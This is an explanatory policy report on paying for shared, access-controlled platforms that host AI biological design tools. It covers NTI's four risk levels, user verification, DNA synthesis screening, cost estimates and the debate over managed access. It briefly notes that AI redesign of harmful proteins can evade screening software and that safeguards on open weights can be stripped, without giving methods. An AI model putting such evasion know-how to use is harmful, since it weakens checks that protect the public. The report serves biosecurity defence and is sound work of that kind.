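# Funding shared biosecurity infrastructure for AI biological design tools

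## What is a shared platform for biological design tools, and what safeguards does it carry?

A biological design tool is an AI model that predicts or designs molecules, genetic sequences or other biological systems. It learns from protein structures, genomes and laboratory measurements, whereas a chatbot learns mostly from text. For example, a tool may predict a protein's folded shape from its sequence, or design a new protein that binds to a target on a diseased cell. Researchers use these tools in drug and vaccine development, agriculture and industrial biotechnology.

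RFdiffusion3, which designs proteins, is a current example. The Institute for Protein Design at the University of Washington released it in December 2025 as open-source software that is free to download. It runs about ten times faster than its predecessor and combines abilities that used to require separate models, according to the *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026), a review by the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI). Boltz-2, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the company Recursion, predicts protein structures and is also open. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 does similar work, but the company sets the terms of use. Nonprofit institutes and government laboratories build tools too, and a few companies, including Isomorphic Labs, keep their latest models private.

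Most biological design tools could do little harm, but a minority raise concern. A model that estimates how easily an emerging virus spreads, or how deadly it is, helps people who design vaccines, but it might also help someone make the virus more contagious or deadly. A shared platform would give developers of such models a common place to offer them, with checks on who uses them. Specialists disagree about how far the danger justifies those checks.

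### Code, training data and weights

A trained model has three parts. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), NTI's main paper on the subject, treats them separately because releasing each one gives away something different.

The code contains the model's architecture and algorithms. A referee may be able to judge what is new in the method from the code alone, but the code can't produce designs by itself. The training data are the examples the model learned from. A competent group with the code, the data and enough computing power could train an equivalent model, so a developer keeps some control by withholding the data, or if the model is very expensive to train. The weights are the numbers the model has learned. Together, the weights and the code make up the working model.

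Once a model's weights are out, its developer can no longer control it. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, train it further on other data (fine-tuning) and pass on copies. They can also remove built-in safeguards, such as a filter that refuses requests about dangerous viruses or a watermark that identifies the model's designs. The developer can't recall the model, because somebody will have kept a copy. A licence can forbid all this, but it will do little to deter someone who is planning an attack.

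With hosted access, by contrast, the model stays on the host's computers. A user sends a request through a web page or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program use another, and receives only the result. The host can see each request, refuse it, close the account, or add a better filter later. Any user can run a hosted version of AlphaFold 3, but only users with an academic or other noncommercial affiliation can download the weights. EvolutionaryScale, the company that developed the protein model ESM3, offers the model through an API and openly provides a smaller version for academic research.

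Hosting also makes models more accessible to biologists who pose no risk but lack the hardware to run open weights or the programming skill to set them up. It is a drawback for some other scientists, since a referee may need the full model to reproduce a result, and a laboratory may want to build on it. Carter and Butchello count both as legitimate reasons for fuller access, and they note that some APIs let users fine-tune a model without seeing its weights.

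These safeguards work only if the host can keep intruders out. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model with unusual hacking ability, to vetted cybersecurity partners. NTI recorded that reports of unauthorised access followed within days.

### Computers and a governing body

Carter and Butchello use "platform" to mean the computers that house one or more tools, together with the body responsible for governing access to those tools. The governing body distinguishes a platform from a rented server. It must decide which tools need protection, who qualifies to use them, what the licence permits, how strong the cybersecurity must be, and what happens when a user behaves oddly.

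A university laboratory could in principle do all this for its own model, but Carter and Butchello warn that even a simple registration process is hard to maintain in groups with few resources or high staff turnover, and the stricter checks need continuing support. On a shared platform, one set of reviewers can serve many tools, and users don't face different checks at each laboratory.

Platforms could take two forms. A funder or research collaboration could host tools for its own community, whose members and projects it already knows. Carter and Butchello think this suits the riskier tools. An independent platform open to anyone would suit less risky tools, where many similar ones exist and users mainly want to compare them. The most widely used tools may therefore not be the ones that need the most safeguards.

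Who runs the platform also matters. Some people Carter and Butchello interviewed thought that a platform run by the US government would be difficult for some foreign scientists to join. One pointed out that researchers may hesitate to identify themselves at all, for fear that their research interests will make them targets of funding cuts or intimidation.

### The four risk levels

Managed access means limiting a tool to users who meet stated criteria, with stricter criteria for riskier tools. Biologists already know the practice from GISAID, a database of influenza and other virus sequences, where users must provide an institutional email address and agree to the terms before they can see the data. The NTI framework, published in January 2026, extends the idea to biological design tools.

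The developer begins by assigning the tool a risk level from 1 to 4. The level depends mainly on how far someone could misuse the model's capabilities. The framework lists scenarios for eight types of tool, adapted from an index by two policy research organisations, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe. Certain features then raise the level: new experimental data that are not publicly available, working designs unlike anything in nature, or an ability to generalise across many organisms. Breadth alone does not give a tool a high level. A very general model of protein sequences is at level 2 if nobody has validated it in the laboratory, while a much narrower model of one gene-therapy virus is at level 3.

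The level and the form of access together determine what a user must show:

| Risk level | Example | To download the full model | To use hosted access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (very low) | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Open to anyone | Open to anyone |
| 2 (low) | General model of protein or genome sequences, without laboratory validation | Identity and a credible affiliation | Open to anyone |
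| 3 (medium) | Designs variants of a gene-therapy virus that evade existing immunity | Identity, affiliation and a reason to use the tool | Identity and a credible affiliation |
| 4 (high) | Trained on genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new laboratory data | Identity, affiliation, reason and a specific project that needs the tool | Identity, affiliation and a reason to use the tool |

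Above level 1, hosted access always lowers the requirement by one step. A person who downloads a model is checked once and can't be monitored afterward, so safety depends entirely on that check. A host can keep monitoring its users and withdraw approval if it approved the wrong person. The size of the reduction is a judgement, chosen more for convenience than from measurement, and Carter and Butchello don't estimate how much risk monitoring removes.

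User verification, which checks who users are and why they want the tool, builds up in the same way. To establish identity and affiliation, the platform automatically checks an email address or phone number and looks for a link to a relevant institution or group. If the user also needs a reason for using the tool, a reviewer confirms their identity more firmly, through a call or a government-issued document, and looks for evidence that they belong to the scientific community, such as publications or conference appearances. The user also completes a training module on misuse, if one exists. For a specific project, the reviewer examines grant documents, looks for institutional oversight and may contact a colleague who knows the plans.

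Such evidence is easier to produce at a long-established university than at a new institute in a poorer country. Several interviewees therefore wanted flexible criteria, and one wanted a human reviewer to make the decision instead of an automated filter.

The framework is informed expert opinion, based on six case-study interviews, interviews with another 15 people and a workshop in September 2025. It includes no trial of whether the checks would stop a determined impostor. Assigning the levels is also a weak point. Carter and Butchello acknowledge that there is no established way to evaluate these capabilities and that many developers lack the expertise for a full assessment, so two careful reviewers could well place the same model at different levels.

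### From upload to approved request

Suppose a university group has built a level 4 tool that predicts how mutations in a family of dangerous viruses affect human immunity. The group has tested some of the predictions in its own laboratory and wants vaccine researchers everywhere to be able to use the tool.

Ideally the process starts before training, when the group compares its plans with the misuse scenarios and sees that its model will need hosting. When the model is ready, the group uploads the code and weights to the platform, along with a description of the training data and laboratory tests. The platform's reviewers and a biosecurity specialist confirm the risk level. The group and the platform then sign an agreement on what to publish, which might include the code but not the weights or the new data. Engineers install the model behind an API, with safeguards that screen requests,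 log use, and trigger further checks on users who exceed a usage threshold.

Suppose a vaccine researcher applies for hosted access to a level 4 tool from a hospital the reviewers have never heard of. She must establish her identity, her affiliation and her reason for needing the tool. She registers with her hospital email address. A reviewer finds the hospital's website and two of her papers, then asks her over video why she needs the tool. She says she wants to know which parts of the virus a vaccine should target. The reviewer accepts this reason, and the platform opens her account after she completes the training module.

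When a researcher submits a viral sequence, the platform screens the request, runs the model and returns a prediction. The model's weights never leave the platform's computers. If she later sends thousands of queries in a night, or asks about a pathogen unrelated to her stated purpose, the system can flag the activity so that staff follow up or the model withholds its output. Several of Carter and Butchello's interviewees said that even simple query counts can reveal unusual use. More sophisticated monitoring is still underdeveloped, and a badly tuned monitor would also obstruct honest researchers.

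If she later needs the weights themselves, she must pass the level 4 download test. She must document a specific project, and a signed licence should bar her from passing the model on. The platform could also let her work with the weights inside a protected computing environment that blocks any export.

### Synthesis screening, the later checkpoint

To turn a design into something physical, most researchers order DNA or RNA from a manufacturer, which adds a second set of checks. This synthesis screening covers both who the customer is and what they order, typically by comparing the order with known dangerous sequences. If an order resembles a pathogen or toxin, manufacturers often ask for proof that the customer's institution is legitimate and a signed approval from its biosafety officer, which is more than the NTI framework would require even at level 4. However, researchers have shown that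 AI tools can rewrite a harmful protein so that screening software no longer recognizes its sequence. A joint effort to patch the software raised detection of such variants to 72% on average, and to 97% for those most likely to still work, NTI reported in September 2026.

Coverage is uneven too, because screening began as a voluntary industry practice. In February 2026, US Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill that would make it mandatory. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes parallel efforts in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand. Some analysts object that the US bill relies on checking for sequence similarity, a method that AI redesign defeats.

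The two checkpoints could reinforce each other. NTI and the company Lattice Automation have built a prototype that creates a cryptographically signed record of how a tool generated or modified a sequence. The record travels with the sequence, so a manufacturer that receives an unfamiliar order can see where the design came from. Neither checkpoint is enough alone. *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026), by the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, an American policy panel, concludes that no single intervention can close the gaps that open models and AI-designed sequences create.

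### What exists today

The idea of a dedicated platform dates back to at least 2024, when NTI's *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools* called for one. When NTI released the framework in January 2026, it said it would engage technical partners to "explore the possibility" of building a platform to demonstrate managed access. About a month later, Jaime Yassif, a senior adviser to NTI's biosecurity programme, wrote more firmly that the next steps were to define the risk tiers clearly and to develop the demonstration platform with partners.

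As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that NTI has built the demonstration platform, which appears to remain a plan. In July 2026, NTI's project page, *Reducing AIxBio Risks*, listed the framework among its pilot projects but did not list a platform. NTI still called the framework "proposed" in its anniversary article of 17 September.

Parts of the design exist elsewhere. Hugging Face, a general website for sharing AI models, lets developers require registration and a licence agreement before a download, and several companies sell hosted access to collections of biological design tools. OpenAI vets the users of GPT-Rosalind, its life-sciences model, and in May 2026 it extended the arrangement to biodefence developers and US government partners, as its *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes. That scheme covers only OpenAI's own model. US national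 laboratories share some tools with vetted collaborators, and staff at one laboratory told Carter and Butchello that they had had no trouble with computing costs or user checks.

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international funder of vaccine development, is preparing what may be the closest thing to a shared platform. Its planned Pandemic Preparedness Engine would combine managed access with data security, risk assessment of the models and possibly an autonomous "biosecurity agent" that monitors for problems. Technical development is only beginning, and CEPI expects the details to change. For now, a university group with a level 4 model and no one to secure it has no purpose-built shared platform it can send the weights to.

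## What does it cost to run such a platform?

Carter and Butchello's interviewees expected a shared platform to be expensive to establish and maintain, but the paper lists the costs without dollar figures. In *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools*, a white paper from the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, Rivera (2025) calls cost the most significant practical barrier to managed access for academic developers but also gives no figure. A rough estimate is still possible from the work each task involves, the spending of comparable academic services and the market price of computing.

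### Computing

A platform needs graphics processors, the chips that run most AI models, and the number depends on how heavily the platform is used. Galaxy, a free academic service that hosts biology software, splits a protein-structure prediction into a search for related sequences and the prediction itself. Galaxy's *ColabFold* (2024) gives a time of a few seconds to a few minutes for each step. At five minutes per prediction, one processor running constantly could make about 105,000 predictions a year. Design work takes more computing, since a researcher may generate thousands of candidates before choosing a few to test.

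A host can limit its costs with a usage quota, but quotas hinder research. Google DeepMind at first allowed each AlphaFold 3 user ten submissions a day. Rivera describes an open letter in which researchers complained that such limits prevented them from evaluating the model properly.

Rental prices vary with the chip, the seller and the length of the contract. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put Nvidia's H100, an older but still capable processor, at $2.95 an hour on 28 November 2026. The newer H200 cost $6.88 and the B200 $9.52. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that six weeks earlier, completed H100 rentals averaged $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53. Customers who commit for a year pay less. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) recorded one-year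 rates of $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 by March 2026.

A platform that guards dangerous models may not want to rent GPUs from the cheapest seller. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025) lists Amazon's price for reserved H100s at about $5.97 an hour and prices across the market from $1.49 to $6.98. Three dollars an hour is therefore a fair middle assumption for an H100 in late 2026, though prices are unstable. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus that could push them down.

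### The interface and user support

Someone has to build the API, install each model behind it and keep both working as the underlying software changes. Rivera points out that academic developers would probably get no extra money or staff for this. Someone also has to write tutorials, answer users' questions and monitor the service for failures.

A small failure in shared infrastructure can affect many people. Boltz models can send their sequence searches to a shared ColabFold server. When a Boltz prediction never finished for a user of the molecular-graphics program ChimeraX, a respondent named Tom on the program's mailing list suggested that the server had probably stopped responding. Running the search locally would avoid relying on the server, but it requires about a terabyte of databases on a fast drive, and Tom warned that it "is not easy to set up."

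*GalaxyTrakr*, a US food-safety platform that hosts genome-analysis tools for people without programming skills, gives some idea of the labour involved. Six people worked out what the platform needed, designed it and chose the tools. One cloud engineer and one bioinformatician then deployed it. Ten people now operate and maintain it, although they also look after other platforms.

### User verification

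Automated checks of an email address cost almost nothing per person, while manual checks take staff time for every applicant. For hosted access, the NTI framework requires a reviewer only at level 4, so a platform that hosted only level 2 and 3 tools could automate most of its checks.

Carter and Butchello report no timings for these checks. An hour seems reasonable for a video call, a search for publications and a short written record. The checks could take longer if the applicant's institution is unfamiliar or the reviewer must confirm project documents with a colleague.

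### Licences and legal advice

A platform needs one agreement with the developer of each tool and another with its users. Developers want different terms. Some want to delay publication of their data or protect a patent application, while others have used data that came with restrictions. Lawyers may also have to consider export controls, privacy rules for human genomes and who is liable if a user causes harm.

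Several of Carter and Butchello's interviewees wanted standard licences or templates, which don't yet exist for biological design tools. Good templates would save money on every tool a platform accepts. The savings would be smaller if the platform also required a contract with each user's institution, as the US health-research programme All of Us does before releasing its more sensitive data.

### Security and risk assessment

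Security is the hardest item to price, because the cost depends on whom the platform needs to keep out. A low-risk model needs about the same basic protection as any commercial website. A level 4 model needs isolated machines, logs that someone reviews and regular break-in tests by outside specialists. Carter and Butchello expect platforms to help set cybersecurity requirements but don't say what those requirements should be. They also say that better monitoring of users will need focused investment, so a platform might have to pay for research as well as for a finished product.

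Risk assessment requires people who know how weapons programmes work and where they get stuck, what other tools an attacker could combine with the model, and who might want to carry out an attack. Assessors also have to repeat the work, because a model that seemed harmless at release may no longer seem so once better data or companion tools appear.

### The six NTI case studies

Carter and Butchello's six case studies cover organisations that had set up or considered managed access to biological data or tools. Two were small, and resources were a problem for both. One of these, an international group, had a tool that disguises dangerous protein sequences to test synthesis screening. It had already used staff time on planning and expected to need more to verify each user. It also expected to pay legal fees for data-use agreements and export-control advice.

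The other was a foundation that shares datasets for training biological models. Working out licences that suited its contributors had taken significant time and legal fees. It also had ongoing hosting fees and the administrative work of meeting each contributor's conditions. It had spent little on verification because it mostly dealt with people it already knew. A platform that serves an existing research community could save money in the same way.

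A US national laboratory with a collection of biodefence tools reported no difficulty with staff, computing costs, user verification or licences. A second national laboratory, which runs a detailed epidemic model for federal agencies, also reported no significant resource problem, although the model's heavy computing needs limit its use. Its staff run each scenario themselves and explain the results in briefings. The other two organisations, an international vaccine-development collaboration and a funder of health research tools, worried more about governance and the lack of guidance than about money.

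A new managed-access tool adds little to the national laboratories' spending because they already pay for the lawyers, security staff and people who vet collaborators that it requires. A small organisation has to start paying for all of these. Six interviews are too few to establish how common either experience is, but they fit Rivera's account of academic groups, which lack both the servers and the staff.

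### What comparable services spend

FlyBase, a database of fruit-fly genetics, is close in size to a modest platform. The Harvard Crimson reported in 2025 that its main US government grant was worth $2 million a year. That grant made up about 90% of FlyBase's funding and paid for the website, a server and about 16 employees, according to The Transmitter's *FlyBase funding squashed amid Harvard grant terminations*. This works out to at most about $125,000 per employee, since the grant also covered the website and server. These figures are from before the government cancelled the grant in 2025. In March 2026 the government restored the American teams' money but not that of the team in Cambridge, England, according to Virtual Fly Brain's *FlyBase Funding* (2026).

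UniProt, the protein database on which many biological design tools depend, is much larger. CSIL's *The Socio-Economic Value of UniProt* (2025) puts its total cost at €14.6 million a year. According to Catalano's *A cost benefit analysis framework for Open Science* (2025), this is the average for 2017 to 2023 and includes the time users spend submitting improvements, so the operators' own spending is somewhat lower. Salaries for curators and software developers account for 70% of the operators' spending, according to UniProt (2025), and the rest covers offices, equipment, consumables and publication costs.

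UniProt has about nine million visitors a year and costs roughly €1.60 per visitor. It can serve so many people this cheaply because no one has to check who they are. An hour of a reviewer's time costs many times €1.60.

*Making genomic data FAIR through effective Data Portals* finds that the US National Institutes of Health usually seems to set aside about 10% of a large genomics project's total budget for its data centre. One current project, on the effects of genetic variation, has $37 million over five years, of which $4 million, or about $800,000 a year, is for its data centre.

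None of these services vets people who apply to use dangerous tools or protects secret model weights. However, FlyBase and UniProt pay curators to read the scientific literature, and a platform for design tools would not need that work. The comparison supports a cost estimate in the low millions of dollars, mostly for staff, but not a more exact figure.

### An illustrative platform

The platform in this example is invented, as are its staffing and workload. It hosts tools from twenty university laboratories and manually checks 2,000 new users a year. It rents eight H100 GPUs, the number in one large Amazon server, and keeps them running all year. Its six employees might be two engineers who maintain the models and the API, a security engineer, a biosecurity specialist, a scientist who helps users and a manager. Each employee costs $200,000 a year, including benefits and overheads. Part-time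 reviewers do the checks at $75 an hour.

| Item (illustration) | Assumption | Cost per year | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | 8 processors × 8,760 hours × $3 | $210,240 | 11% |
| Staff | 6 people × $200,000 | $1,200,000 | 65% |
| Manual user checks | 2,000 checks × 1 hour × $75 | $150,000 | 8% |
| Legal work, security and audits | Lump sum | $300,000 | 16% |
| **Total** | | **$1,860,240** | **100%** |

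The total is about $1.9 million. Rounding it up to $2 million leaves about $140,000 for storage, insurance and other items missing from the list. The discussion of who might pay uses the rounded figure, while the comparisons and per-user costs that follow use the exact total. Employees and reviewers account for 73% of that total, about the same share as salaries at UniProt. The budget covers a normal year of operation and has no separate allowance for designing and building the platform.

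### Twenty laboratories on their own

Suppose each of the twenty laboratories sets up managed access for its own tool. Each rents one processor, hires one person, checks 100 users and spends $50,000 on legal work and security. That comes to about $284,000 per laboratory, or $5.7 million for all twenty.

| Item (illustration) | One laboratory | Twenty laboratories | Shared platform | Saved by sharing |
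|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | $26,280 | $525,600 | $210,240 | $315,360 |
| Staff | $200,000 | $4,000,000 | $1,200,000 | $2,800,000 |
| Manual user checks | $7,500 | $150,000 | $150,000 | $0 |
| Legal work, security and audits | $50,000 | $1,000,000 | $300,000 | $700,000 |
| **Total** | **$283,780** | **$5,675,600** | **$1,860,240** | **$3,815,360** |

Nearly three-quarters of the saving comes from staff. Without a shared platform, twenty laboratories would each need someone to maintain an API and answer email, and one person is unlikely to have expertise in engineering, security and biosecurity. Working separately, the laboratories would pay three times as much and probably get weaker safeguards. The legal saving depends on how far developers accept common terms, because a platform that negotiated twenty different licences would lose much of it.

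Sharing also reduces the number of processors needed, because one laboratory's users can use processors that another laboratory would have left idle. The reduction is smaller when everyone is busy at the same time, such as during an outbreak, when users of several virus models might all want results in the same week.

The example shows no saving on user checks because it gives each laboratory its own 100 users. In practice, many researchers would want several tools. All of Us uses what Rivera calls a "passport" model, in which a user completes the screening and training once and then only describes each new project. If each of the 2,000 users wanted tools from three laboratories, separate laboratories would carry out 6,000 checks for $450,000, while a shared platform with a passport could still carry out 2,000 for $150,000.

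Few laboratories, however, would spend $284,000 a year on managed access. Most would release their models openly or keep them private, which costs very little. Nobody would therefore recover the $3.8 million, and nearly all of the platform's cost would be new spending for a funder.

Sharing also saves money only if enough laboratories join. If the platform's staff, processors and legal budget stay the same and only the number of user checks falls, seven laboratories are enough to make it cheaper than separate arrangements, but with six it would be slightly more expensive.

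### Which costs grow

The costs of computing and manual checks grow with the number of users. In the illustration, if average use stays the same, each additional user adds $75 for checks and about $105 for computing, or about $180 in total. The other $1.5 million stays roughly fixed at first. The average cost is therefore about $930 per user with 2,000 users, and would fall to about $330 with 10,000. The $330 figure is optimistic, because six employees would struggle to support five times as many users.

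Other costs grow with the number of tools. Every new tool needs a risk assessment, an agreement with its developer, installation and upkeep, even if only thirty people use it. A platform with many obscure tools could therefore cost more than one with a few popular ones.

### Which assumption matters most

The number of employees affects the total most. One extra person costs nearly as much as all eight processors. With three employees, the illustrative total would be about $1.3 million, and with ten, the size of the team that runs GalaxyTrakr and its sister platforms, it would be about $2.7 million. The total also depends on pay. With six employees at FlyBase's maximum average of $125,000, it would fall to $1.4 million, although security engineers may well cost more than database curators.

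The price of processors makes much less difference. At the March 2026 contract price of $2.35 an hour, the total would be $1.8 million. At the late-November price of a B200 it would be $2.3 million, and a B200 is faster, so the platform might need fewer of them. Heavier use would matter more. If researchers ran large design jobs that needed 40 H100s, the total would reach $2.7 million. If each manual check took three hours instead of one, the total would be about $2.2 million.

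The $300,000 for legal work, security and audits has the least evidence behind it. It might be enough for a platform whose tools are mostly at levels 2 and 3, but it could be far too low for one that holds level 4 weights and whose operators expect attacks from a foreign intelligence service.

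## Is a safeguarded platform worth paying for?

Funders underinvest in a shared platform only if it would be worth more than it costs, and some specialists doubt that it would. Rivera makes the fullest case against it in a September 2025 white paper for the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), calling managed access "not the most appropriate control" for today's biological design tools.

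### The EBRC argument for waiting

Rivera's main complaint is that nobody has defined a threat model, which would describe who might attack, what they would need and which step a tool would make easier. Without one, it is unclear which tools need protection, who should run the checks and who should pass them. Developers of large language models have a fairly settled list of capabilities that worry them, but developers of biological design tools don't.

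The amount of computing used in training is a poor substitute for such a list. A 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, required developers to report models trained mainly on biological data with more than 10²³ computing operations. AlphaFold 3, which used 1.38 × 10²³, would have exceeded the threshold. The original RFdiffusion used less than 1/400 of the threshold, but it designs proteins that don't exist in nature, which could be more hazardous than predicting the shapes of existing ones.

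Restrictions also hinder research, and they can prompt other groups to build the open copies that the restrictions were meant to prevent. Fine-tuning a model normally requires its weights, and connecting it to other software requires its code. The researchers who objected to AlphaFold 3's daily quota also complained that *Nature* had published the model without its code, which even the referees could not see. They warned that other groups would waste time rebuilding the model, as had happened with AlphaFold 2 and its open recreation, OpenFold.

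Managed access is also prohibitively expensive for academic groups, and Rivera adds that they are poorly placed to judge which strangers to trust. On this view, managed access would for now probably hinder legitimate science more than it would improve security.

Rivera expects riskier tools in the near to medium term and wants public infrastructure, perhaps at national laboratories, ready to host them. Rivera and NTI therefore disagree mostly about when to start and how many tools to include. Some protein designers argue that a design is harmless until somebody makes it. Rivera replies that better tools will need less laboratory testing to find a design that works, and that it is safer to catch a threat at the design stage.

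### How supporters of managed access reply

Carter and Butchello would require no checks for hosted access to most tools, because checks would start at level 3 and they expect fewer tools at levels 3 and 4. They also want platforms to give referees the full model when a review requires it. An API that allows fine-tuning answers part of Rivera's objection, but it won't help a group that wants to change the model's architecture.

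They say less about the missing threat models, and their misuse scenarios are only a starting point for these. They largely agree with Rivera on cost. However, the cost objection applies to a laboratory that must build its own system, so it is an argument for sharing one.

Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) argue in *Know Your Scientist* that software can't reliably predict whether a new protein is harmful, so a host should concentrate on whether it trusts the user. Their model is the "know your customer" rules that banks follow to prevent money laundering.

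Under their proposal, a researcher applies through a university, company or other research institution, which confirms the researcher's identity and vouches for the project. The host decides which institutions to trust, with stricter requirements for riskier models. It then screens outputs and monitors use, much as a platform under the NTI framework would, and reviewers judge each alert against the user's stated purpose. Virus-like sequences, for example, are normal from someone working on an influenza vaccine but suspicious from someone who claims to study mitochondria. Institutions can sponsor independent researchers, and hosts would share a list of users who have lost access.

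Feldman and colleagues say that the extra work for researchers is minimal, because they already seek institutional approval for grants and laboratory work, and that hosts could start without any new law. The proposal would spare small laboratories from vetting strangers, but it would move some of the vetting cost to universities. The evidence for it is an analogy with banking. Banks process huge numbers of payments under such rules, so customers evidently tolerate them, but that doesn't show how many criminals the rules stop.

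Vouching is also weakest against people who already have respectable affiliations. In *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools*, Moulange, Alexanian and colleagues (2023) expected misuse to come first from well-resourced, competent actors, such as state weapons programmes or people inside existing research facilities. A state programme could give its staff the paperwork they need to be vouched for.

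### What the tools can do, and how many have safeguards

The index that supplied NTI's misuse scenarios also rated 57 leading tools. According to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, it rated 13 "Red", meaning high concern, and 15 "Amber", which calls for case-by-case assessment. The other 29 raised less concern. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which appears to use the same results, adds that 61.5% of the high-concern tools, which would be eight of the 13, were fully open source.

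Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models released since September 2024, and only 3.2% have any documented safeguard. Most of the models with safeguards are large general-purpose language models. When those language models are excluded, the share falls to 1.4%, or fewer than twenty models. Only 2.5% of all the models have a documented risk assessment. The figures come mostly from AI-assisted reading of published papers, although Epoch AI manually checked every reported safeguard.

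The lack of assessments is more worrying than the low rate of safeguards, since a harmless model doesn't need safeguards. It suggests that most developers never checked whether their models were dangerous. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review published in September, similarly observes that developers often release models openly by default, without deliberately assessing the risk.

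The tools are improving, though unevenly. *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety* (Aharony, 2026) cites a model trained only on sequences from before 2020 that predicted 66% of the common mutations that later appeared in a key part of the COVID-19 virus. Another group used the genome model Evo 2 to design viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the 285 designs they made in the laboratory worked. That result is remarkable, but 94% of the designs failed, and these viruses don't infect people.

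The US National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) found that biological models had only a limited ability to predict how a pathogen causes disease. In August 2026 Steph Guerra, lead author of a RAND report on AI-enabled biological weapons, said that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed", according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). Guerra was more concerned about open tools and data, including those from universities, than about those that drug companies keep private. Rivera is therefore probably right that most current tools don't need managed access, but the 13 in the Red category are a reason to have a safeguarded platform for the exceptions.

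### Similar models are already public

If a hosted model can do little that a public one can't, an attacker will use the public one, and the platform will inconvenience only honest researchers.

Withholding weights may not be enough either. Only about 23% of the models in Epoch AI's database have open weights, but 46% have open training data, which a competent group may be able to use to retrain them. Moulange and colleagues estimated in 2023 that the computing to train RoseTTAFold, a popular protein-folding model, would cost only about $10,000.

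General-purpose AI could weaken the restrictions further. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that advanced systems may increasingly be able to approximate parts of a restricted tool from public papers and software. According to Axios, Anthropic announced in August 2026 that its general-purpose model Claude had designed proteins that bind to 14 targets. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* puts open-weight language models only about four months behind closed ones. If open design tools lagged by a similar amount, a platform would delay an attacker by months.

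The best reply is that a platform could protect models that don't exist yet. Yassif argues that trying to remove old data from the internet would be futile, but that most of the data needed to train future biological models has yet to be generated. A model built on new, unpublished measurements of dangerous viruses can't be copied for $10,000, because someone would first have to repeat the experiments. The NTI framework places such models at level 4. A platform would add very little security by hosting twenty ordinary structure predictors, but it might add a good deal by hosting two or three of these models.

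### Would the money do more elsewhere?

Synthesis screening is the obvious competitor for funding. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), from the American think tank IFP, describes a comparison of more than 200 points at which someone could interrupt a biological attack. IFP and its partners found none as promising as synthetic DNA. Nearly every route to an engineered pandemic pathogen requires it, and only about 200 companies worldwide make gene-length DNA. The comparison may not settle how screening ranks against hosting, because IFP is campaigning for screening and the alternatives it names are laboratory equipment, such as pipettes and biosafety cabinets.

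The economic evidence is still better for screening than for a platform. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe estimated, in an analysis cited by IFP, that mandatory screening in the United Kingdom would return £3.50 for every £1 spent, a net gain of £150 million a year over 20 years. Those figures imply a cost of about £60 million a year.

Extra money could also achieve a lot. IFP counts fewer than 50 people in the world who work full-time on securing DNA synthesis. At $200,000 each, $2 million would pay for ten more, an increase of more than a fifth. But IFP thinks laws requiring companies to screen orders must come first, and funding can't directly produce those laws.

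Hosting one dangerous tool on a safeguarded platform achieves little while an equally capable one remains open, because anyone can see which models are free to download. Screening can work without full coverage. In IFP's modelling, patchy screening achieves almost nothing, because a determined buyer can find a company that doesn't screen, but protection improves rapidly once more than 50–60% of companies take part. IFP's target is 80% rather than 100%, partly because buyers can't tell which companies will check them.

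A platform could at least check its users with the cheaper methods used to screen DNA customers. IFP cites a study in which AI-assisted customer checks cost $1.18 each, compared with $14.04 with a human reviewer, and were at least as accurate. Even at $14.04 each, 2,000 checks would cost about $28,000, while the illustrative budget allows $150,000.

The other competitor is control of training data. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, propose five Biosecurity Data Levels for newly created data:

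| Level | What an AI model could learn from the data |
|---|---|
| 0 | Everything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data and stays unrestricted |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms |
| 2 | Properties such as host range in virus families that could cause animal pandemics |
| 3 | Properties such as transmissibility and virulence in virus families that infect people |
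| 4 | How variants of potential pandemic viruses become more dangerous than the known natural forms |

The levels have some experimental support. The developers of ESM3 and Evo 2 left certain virus data out of training, and both models then performed worse on tasks involving those viruses. Evo 2 improved when some of Bloomfield's co-authors trained it further on viruses that infect people. But some models need only ordinary sequence data to predict how well a virus will spread. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that the levels will need revising if future models can generalise well from such data.

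Data controls could reduce the need for a platform, since developers could release a model more safely if attackers lacked the data to retrain it. But they could also increase that need. For the most sensitive data, Bloomfield and colleagues recommend secure computing environments where approved scientists bring their code to the data and take away only checked results. If a model were trained there on highly hazardous data, its raw weights could not leave the environment, so someone would have to host it. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), an essay from the University of Virginia, also treats controls on data and on model access as complementary.

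Most specialists want several layers of defence. Participants in a discussion reported by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) favoured model safeguards and access controls alongside synthesis screening. If a funder had only $2 million and had to choose between screening and a platform, screening would probably be the better use of the money today. A platform becomes a stronger option as universities build models using new pathogen data.

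### The break-even calculation

A safeguarded platform pays for itself if the amount by which it reduces the yearly probability of a catastrophe, multiplied by the loss from that catastrophe, exceeds its yearly cost.

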